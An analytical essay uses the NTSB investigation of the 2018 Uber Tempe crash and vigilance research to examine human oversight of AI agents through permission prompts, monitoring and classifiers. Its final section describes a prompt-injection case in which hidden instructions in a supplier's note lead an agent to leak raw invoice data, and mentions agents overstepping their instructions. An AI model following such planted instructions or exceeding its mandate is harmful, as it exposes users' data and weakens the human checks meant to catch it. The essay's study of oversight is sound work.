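# Lessons from the Uber Tempe crash for human oversight of AI agents

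## The Tempe crash and what the investigators found

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's owner, the ride-hailing company Uber, had put an employee in the driver's seat to take over if the computer made a mistake. The employee had been looking down at a phone and turned the wheel two hundredths of a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, spent twenty months on the case. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why the computer failed to recognise Herzberg and why the employee did not intervene in time.

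The employee was a human backup, a person assigned to catch and stop an automated system's mistakes. Organisations now also assign human backups to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The Tempe crash is useful for thinking about these arrangements because the evidence is so complete. Investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of the operator and the company's written rules, so they could compare what the computer and the operator did, often timed to a tenth of a second, with what the company had expected of them.

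### The test programme and the operator's job

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, founded in 2015 to develop self-driving vehicles, ran the tests. In Tempe it kept 40 modified Volvo XC90 SUVs and employed 254 operators to sit in them. The car that hit Herzberg was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop through the city. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the computer in control.

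Each car had an automated driving system, which takes over the whole driving task, even if only in certain places or conditions. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) contrasted this with the partial automation sold in ordinary cars, where the driver must keep monitoring the road. The distinction was less clear for Uber's system because it was still in development. On a mapped route the computer steered, accelerated, braked, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights, but Uber expected it to make errors and relied on the operator to deal with them. Sumwalt observed that it may not be immediately apparent who controls a test car of this kind.

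Uber's procedures gave the operator four duties once the system was running:

- watch the road and the behaviour of the automated driving system;
- take control in an emergency to avoid a collision;
- keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal;
- report unusual events, using a tablet mounted in the middle of the dashboard (a task that a second employee had handled until the autumn of 2017).

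According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a supporting document on how Uber ran the programme, the hovering rule applied "at all times". Uber also forbade operators to use a hand-held phone while driving a test vehicle, and posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. New operators trained for at least three weeks. On a closed course, they practised with motorised dummies simulating pedestrians, including some who crossed where there was no crosswalk.

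The reviewer of an AI agent, who approves, watches or checks its actions, has a job comparable to the Uber operator's. Both do little of the work themselves but have to stay ready for the occasional action that goes wrong. Looking at sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Uber likewise chose the route, and the computer made the choices from moment to moment. A reviewer often works through permission prompts, which are requests for approval shown before the agent takes an action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that made an automatic check the normal setting for many users, describes developers "clicking through" such prompts. The comparison is limited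 because a prompt stops the agent until someone answers, whereas the Uber car kept moving at 44 mph whether or not anyone was watching. But a reviewer who lets an agent run and only watches it is in much the same position as the operator.

### How the software predicted where things would go

The computer had plenty of warning that something was in the road, but it failed to work out what the thing was and where it was heading. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigation's technical supplement, describes this failure step by step.

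The system used cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. When these sensors detected an object, the software tracked it, calculated its speed and heading, and labeled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" if it was unknown. The software usually assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It then used the goal and the object's tracking history, a record of its past positions, to generate possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car adjusted its speed or steering.

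This procedure worked badly for objects that were hard to label. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the software then had to predict the object's path from its label alone. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, and the software treated it as stationary. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

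The path of someone crossing a wide road at walking pace is easy to predict from a few successive positions. Without those positions, the person looks like a stationary object or a slow vehicle that will presumably stay in its lane.

### The last six seconds

The times and speeds below come from the timeline that the NTSB assembled from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path, or event |
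|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
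| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds; the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away. She was about ten feet out from the median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form, and had not yet reached the through lanes. The system tracked her continuously from then on, but over the next four seconds it kept changing its label for her, and with every change it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. Some labels lasted long enough for a little history to build up, at 3.9 seconds before impact, at moments in the next second or so, and again at 2.5 seconds. Each time, the software predicted that she would travel with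 the traffic in the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had gone back to classifying her as "other", so it treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, and three tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path. The planned manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the system registered for the first time that a collision was imminent.

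Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such a situation, and not to brake hard after that if a crash had become unavoidable. The alert therefore sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet away. The operator steered left, the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already been slowing, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

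If the system had alerted the operator when it recognised the emergency, she would have had barely more than a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would probably have noticed Herzberg about 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve, and would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to react. The computer gave no sign of trouble until it was too late, so the operator had to find the hazard herself by watching the road.

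### A pedestrian where the software expected none

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian during those 5.6 seconds. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured speed, and only if the label "pedestrian" did not change.

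The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how these faults are related. In the factual part of its final report, it attributes the missing label to Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk. In the analysis, it treats the wrong label, the discarded tracking history and the missing goal as separate faults that together made a correct prediction impossible. The second account seems better, because the investigators also state that the software could identify pedestrians and, with steady tracking, could predict a crossing in the middle of a block.

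Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered them while the computer was driving. The company had therefore anticipated the hazard in its training but had not accounted for it in the software that the operators were backing up. Running a test programme this way is defensible if the human backup is dependable. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated.

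After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. In the simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. The result supports the investigators' diagnosis, though not conclusively. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case it already knew, and the NTSB noted that the newer version contained other changes, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

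### What the early accounts got wrong

Much of the first press coverage relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, a four-page document from May 2018 that carried a warning that later work might correct it. Fortune (2018), for example, used it to report that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, and that Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator. The final report gives the time as 1.2 seconds and describes an alert that was practically useless.

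The more important correction concerns the operator, who had told investigators that she was monitoring the system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. The preliminary report repeated this without comment. Records from the streaming service later showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. According to the interface tablet's log, she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and it had displayed nothing in that time that called for a response.

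Investigators who visited the site at the same hour as the crash found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to have seen her. The early account had also made her sound nearly invisible, describing dark clothing and a stretch of road that the streetlights did not directly illuminate, and the car's video does look very dark. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the crash car could make out a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That distance is a maximum because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone was there. An ordinary driver at 45 mph would have needed to be closer, but 637 feet is well over the 350 feet at which the radar first detected Herzberg.

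### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then named three failings at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group that contributed to the crash:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of the operators;
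- a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' automation complacency.

It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture, by which it meant the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety. At the time of the crash, the group had no operational safety division of its own and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

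Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The investigators treated it as an effect that a company should foresee and guard against, but they did not excuse the operator. They called her phone use deliberate and also described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He pointed out that the operator knew the rule against phones, and he also applied the term complacency to Uber's managers, who had cut back on supervision because the tests were going smoothly.

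Two further factors lay outside the company. One was Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Toxicology tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment. The investigators could not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet to the north, but the median also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

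The other was weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. When Uber began testing in the state, the governor's rules required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement about safety. Uber filed nothing because it always had an operator on board. In effect, the state accepted a human backup as a sufficient safeguard without asking whether the backup worked.

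### The findings, and what the investigators ruled out

The final report contains 19 findings. Only two are about the operator's conduct. The investigators found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, and that the operator's long distraction kept her from detecting Herzberg in time. Eleven findings concern Uber. In these, the investigators criticise several of its practices, including how it handled the software's known limits, its restrictions on emergency braking, its removal of the second operator and its failure to use its video recordings of operators. They also credit Uber with fixing some problems after the crash. Three findings concern federal and state regulation, and three cover Herzberg's crossing, the emergency response and the causes that the investigators excluded. The sentence on probable cause alone gives a misleading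 idea of where the investigators found most of the problems.

The NTSB also ruled out the explanations that come to mind first. It found that the operator's licence, driving experience and knowledge of the automated driving system played no part. She had completed her training, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. It found no evidence of fatigue. She had had time to sleep for seven hours before the day of the crash and for more than twelve the night before that. The car had no mechanical fault that investigators could find, and its sensors had reported no failures.

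They also concluded that alcohol or drugs had not impaired the operator, but on weaker evidence. Nobody took a blood sample. A police specialist in recognising drug use examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test, and Uber did not do the test its own policy required after a crash. Despite that gap, the evidence suggests she was a trained and rested employee who knew the route and had been told the rules. More training of the same kind, or a stricter check of driving records, would probably not have prevented the crash.

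The NTSB's findings, including its "probable cause," explain the crash and are not legal judgments. Under federal regulations, the agency investigates to establish facts and prevent further accidents, and it does not assign fault or determine liability. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages arising from the accident. The criminal case against the operator was a separate proceeding.

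## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

A camera inside the Uber car recorded where the operator looked. The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes it spent on public roads before the crash. According to the NTSB, the operator spent 34% of that moving time, or nearly eleven minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began six seconds before impact, a moment before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

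The operator's longest glance away from the road came on the first lap of the drive, about 23 and a half minutes before the crash, on the same stretch. She looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. Nothing happened, and she had reason to expect that nothing would, because she had already completed 73 laps and the fleet had completed about 50,000.

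The operator could still react to a warning. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the automated driving system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and soon switched the system back on. She failed to keep watching for trouble when no warning came. Psychologists have studied that task since the 1940s and found that people do it badly.

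### Watching for rare events

Wartime radar operators were missing submarines on their screens, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to study the problem. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second, for two hours. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that. This decline in how well people detect rare events the longer they watch for them is usually called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes Mackworth's work as the first major laboratory research on the subject.

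Researchers have since found the same decline in many jobs. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic control work, and could fall within 5 minutes among lifeguards. The paper also acknowledges that laboratory results do not always carry over to the workplace and that experienced operators can partly compensate. This makes the size of the decline in a particular job hard to predict.

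Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves, whereas people who supervise automation have to find only the ones it misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch whatever the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught far fewer of the routine's failures than people with varying reliability. Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor routine, so predictability seems to matter as well as quality.

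In a second experiment in the same paper, people whose only task was checking the systems caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Parasuraman and Manzey made this finding central to their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which the NTSB drew on for its definition of automation complacency. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. But Uber had given its operator only one main task, plus an occasional note on a tablet. She added the competing task herself by watching a television show. The 1993 experiments help explain why someone doing two tasks neglects the one that seems to need no attention, but not why she took on a second task.

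More recent experiments have used automation that almost never fails, which is closer to the Uber operator's experience. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the miss, and 67% noticed the false alarm. Those who overlooked the mistakes came to trust the automation more, so overlooking a mistake can strengthen the trust that led a supervisor to overlook it.

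Driving simulators give similar results. *Death By Uber 3*, part of the psychologist Marc Green's long analysis of the crash, describes a 2020 study by Fu and colleagues in which an automated car had to detect pedestrians stepping into the road. When the car missed some of them, its supervisors stayed alert and braked in time. When it detected every pedestrian until it missed one in the last trial, most of the supervised cars hit that pedestrian.

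The role of trust is less certain than these results suggest. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found that, among people who already trusted a highly automated system, each further point of trust added almost ten seconds to the time they took to resume manual work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce this result. Trust had no effect, but people who felt more engaged in the task responded faster.

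### Rare problems and the threshold for reporting them

People can look at the right place and still miss a problem. When people search pictures for a target that appears in 10% of them or fewer, they can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists studies that found the same weakness in trained people, including radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. The cause is a low base rate, which is the share of all items or actions that are harmful.

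Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, divides performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a real problem from something harmless. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a problem. Let H be the catch rate, F the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

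- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of problems and wrongly reports 16% of harmless items. If the criterion rises to 0.8 and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate drops to 58% and the false alarm rate to about 4%. The reviewer can still distinguish problems from harmless items as well as before, but now misses 42% of problems instead of 16%.

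Rare targets produce this pattern. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches for rare targets (in 1% to 30% of displays) and common ones (in 40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. Most of the rare-target conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, whereas a fatal error once in some 50,000 laps is a rate of about 0.002%.

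The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The Uber operator got similar feedback on every uneventful lap. A person who approves an AI agent's commands may never learn which ones did harm, so their shift could be weaker. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as problems.

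### Four explanations and the remedies they suggest

Researchers disagree about why attention fails in these ways. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the vigilance decrement as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but says its cause is still unexplained after more than 75 years. The main proposed explanations imply different remedies.

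| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Continuous watching uses up a limited mental resource | Shorter spells of watching, with rest |
| Underload and mind-wandering | The task gives people too little to do, and their thoughts drift | A more active task |
| Learned trust | Long experience of success teaches people that checking is seldom worth the effort | Experience of the automation failing |
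| Stricter threshold | People who expect few problems demand more evidence before reporting one | More frequent problems, or more emphasis on the cost of a miss |

If depletion causes the lapses, extra work should tire a watcher further, but if underload causes them, it should rouse a bored one. The older experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because many recorded only how often people detected the target. In *Beyond detection rate* (2025), Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that this figure can fall because sensitivity drops, meaning people become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because the criterion rises, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review, describes an argument that much of the decline over time comes from the criterion and reflects motivation and effort. If so, rest alone would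 help less than its advocates hope. Sharpe and colleagues argue instead that attention has limits that effort cannot reliably overcome. They note that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence for mind-wandering. The study analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Adding target rarity to statistical models that already included mind-wandering improved their predictions only slightly.

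The paper's title overstates this result, and its authors conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Two other findings give further reason for doubt. First, the rare-target group reported clearly more mind-wandering only after displays that contained a target. Because targets appeared at random, people's minds should have wandered just as often before the other displays, so finding or missing the T may have influenced their answers. Second, mind-wandering was associated with more false alarms as well as more misses, whereas rare targets usually bring fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold for reporting a target explains that drop in false alarms better than mind-wandering does.

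Some remedies that the theory suggested might work have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people catch more of them, and this also increased false alarms. The result supports the threshold explanation, at least for people who are looking at the display.

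The Uber operator was not looking, so a stricter threshold cannot explain why she failed to see Herzberg. Mental exhaustion during the trip cannot explain why she turned to her phone, because her account began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Underload and learned trust fit the timing better, since both could have built up over months of laps. The fleet's record would have encouraged trust. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber logged 37 other crashes and incidents with the computer in control, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

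### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the design problem behind these findings in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. People usually end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

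Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to monitor automation or to take over from it. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires practised skill and a current understanding of the process, but someone who only watches gradually loses the skill and has little reason to keep up the understanding. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also be unable to tell when its decisions are wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

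She also considered the obvious remedies. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A company can make operators keep a log, but they can write down numbers without taking them in. Uber's test programme shows how the two jobs left to the operator can make each other harder. The operator had to notice the software's mistakes and, because Uber suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms, also had to handle the emergencies that left the least time to react.

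Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Later research supports her general point more firmly than her half-hour limit. Some workers get worse at monitoring within five minutes, while people in the 1993 study who had no other task kept detecting failures well. Sharpe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI tools in radiology, hospital triage and process control. With these tools, people who once looked for problems themselves now supervise software that does it.

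### Whether looking away can be rational

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

A person who is looking at one thing cannot look at another, so how often they should check a system depends on how quickly it changes, how likely it is to fail and how much harm a missed failure would do, compared with the value of looking elsewhere. A system that seldom fails may deserve few checks. Even someone who checks at exactly the right rate will miss a failure that starts and finishes between two checks. So a missed failure alone does not prove complacency. An investigator also has to show that the person checked less often than they should have, which requires a standard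 for how often to check.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to results from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with consistently reliable automation fell further short of it, as the complacency account predicts, but they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse. The objection is therefore a serious problem for the laboratory evidence, which has often relied on a low catch rate as the only proof of complacency.

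This argument is much weaker against the glance data from Tempe. Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road, and road conditions limit how long anyone can safely look away. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg, and a three-second glance can use up most or all of that time. The operator took seven glances at least that long in three minutes. One lasted 26.5 seconds, which no reasonable rule for checking a city road where pedestrians regularly cross would allow.

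Her own experience was also weaker evidence than it probably felt. If she had driven 73 laps without a serious crash, the crash rate could still have been as high as one in 25 laps, at the usual 95% confidence level. The fleet's much longer record justified more confidence. Even then, the low risk made looking away seem to have little downside for the operator, while a pedestrian would suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

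### Misconduct or complacency

A simpler explanation is that the operator broke a rule she knew about because she wanted to watch television. She set the phone up before the car left the garage and later told investigators it had been in her purse. People whose attention fades during a dull task do not normally plan their distraction in advance. The NTSB accepted that the distraction was deliberate but still called it a typical effect of complacency.

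Green goes further and treats intent as irrelevant. He argues that the Tempe police were wrong to judge the operator by the standards of ordinary drivers, because supervising automation slows anyone's reactions. He cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a car entering their lane, while supervisors of a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds. He concludes that the operator would probably have hit Herzberg even if she had been watching the road.

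A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond, like those in the simulator, could have stopped in time if she had seen Herzberg as soon as the road straightened, and could have slowed the car considerably if she had seen her a little later. At the braking rate the police measured, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet. The car had 243 feet when it left the curve, which left roughly 2.7 seconds to respond. The NTSB put this time at 1.9 seconds, but the investigators appear to have subtracted the time a full stop takes from the time to impact at constant speed. That gives too low a figure, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

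The NTSB's finding is well supported for operators in general. Uber caught 18 of its operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and the real number was probably higher because the company seldom checked the videos. Trust in automation also seems to affect this kind of behaviour. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers who trusted an automated car more spent more time watching videos unrelated to driving. The experiment cannot explain why someone would defy an employer's rule, because nobody in it was breaking one, but it does show where drivers' attention goes when they feel safe. A company that relies on a human backup should expect some of its operators to behave like this, whatever the cause.

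The finding is weaker as a diagnosis of this particular operator. The NTSB's definition of complacency is so broad that almost any distraction in an automated car would count. Much of the research it cites is about people who missed failures while doing their assigned tasks. The investigators also analysed the operator's glances on only one trip. They could have used recordings of her earlier laps, if Uber kept them, to test whether months of reliable driving by the car had eroded her attention. If so, her glances at the console should have become longer and more frequent over that time. If she had simply been willing to watch television at work, the recordings might have shown her doing so from her first shifts alone in the car.

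## How approving an AI agent's actions becomes a habit

The Uber operator had only seconds to react to Herzberg. An agent waits at a permission prompt, so its reviewer has time to read the command twice, look up an unfamiliar option or ask a colleague.

Reviewers use little of the time available to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant during an imaginary day of email, travel and purchases. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

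### Where the comparison with the driver breaks down

Unlike the Uber operator, who had no signal to tell her when to look, a reviewer who gets a permission prompt knows exactly when to look. But the danger may not be visible in the text, whereas a pedestrian in the road is easy to recognise.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Sometimes the danger depends on the user's computer. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game about approving agents' commands. One disputed prompt in the game concerned a settings file. Reading the file is harmless on some machines, but on others it exposes passwords that developers keep there.

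The danger can also lie in steps before the one the reviewer is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who reads the request carefully can still approve it by mistake.

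The pause also stops the agent's work, and the reviewer is usually the person who wants that work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal with the agent while also judging whether each of its steps is safe. Every careful check delays that goal, so a reviewer has a reason to click "approve" even when they aren't bored or distracted.

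### Checking before, during and after an action

Permission prompts are only one way to oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Once an agent has started work, a person can check an action at three points, and inattention has a different effect at each.

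| Point of the check | What the reviewer does | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Answers a permission prompt | The agent waits |
| During the work | Watches the output and interrupts | The agent carries on |
| After the action | Reads the finished work or a log of the actions | The action has already taken effect |

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards has the most time and context, but cannot prevent a deletion or a leak, and may find no trace of either in the finished work.

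Many developers combine these checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited what the agent had done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that how closely people check depends on the risk of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

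### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reports an experiment on the first of these checks. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Approving the command had no effect because only the displayed text had changed.

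Anthropic found that 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. When the company ran the same commands through its classifier, a program that automatically decides whether to allow an action, the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate did not change. This decline looks like the effect of repetition and fits older research on vigilance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it placed the command at random. If some sessions had more prompts because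 those testers worked quickly, the late group would include more people who approved prompts without reading them.

About 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen enough prompts to be worn down by them. Repetition within the session explains only the later drop, from 17% to 5%, in the share who did not approve. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, failed to understand the commands or not cared what happened in a test environment. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, a break would do little to help a reviewer who cannot understand the command.

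The study's most serious limitation is probably that the testers faced no consequences. They were paid to work on an artificial project and could not lose any data of their own. Developers guarding a company's database might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

Anthropic also designed, commissioned and published the study while announcing that the classifier would become the default in a product it sells. The study reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier each caught, but not how many harmless ones the testers refused. Without the second figure, nobody can calculate whether the testers failed to tell dangerous commands from safe ones or could do so but required too much evidence before refusing.

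The result does not show that the classifier beats a careful expert. When Anthropic introduced the classifier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported that an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated similar advice in August. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the argument that people tire of prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims in the same announcement about resisting hidden malicious instructions.

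### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's usage data shows that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company reported 93% in an earlier post. A high approval rate alone is very weak evidence that people are approving prompts without reading them.

Let b be the base rate of harmful actions among the prompts, with H again the catch rate and F the share of harmless actions refused. Then:

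- approval rate = 1 − bH − (1 − b)F

If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a reviewer who refuses every harmful action and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything unread. When harmful actions are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on F, the rate at which people refuse harmless actions. Users who refuse 3% of prompts may be stopping harmful actions, or they may just want the agent to do something else.

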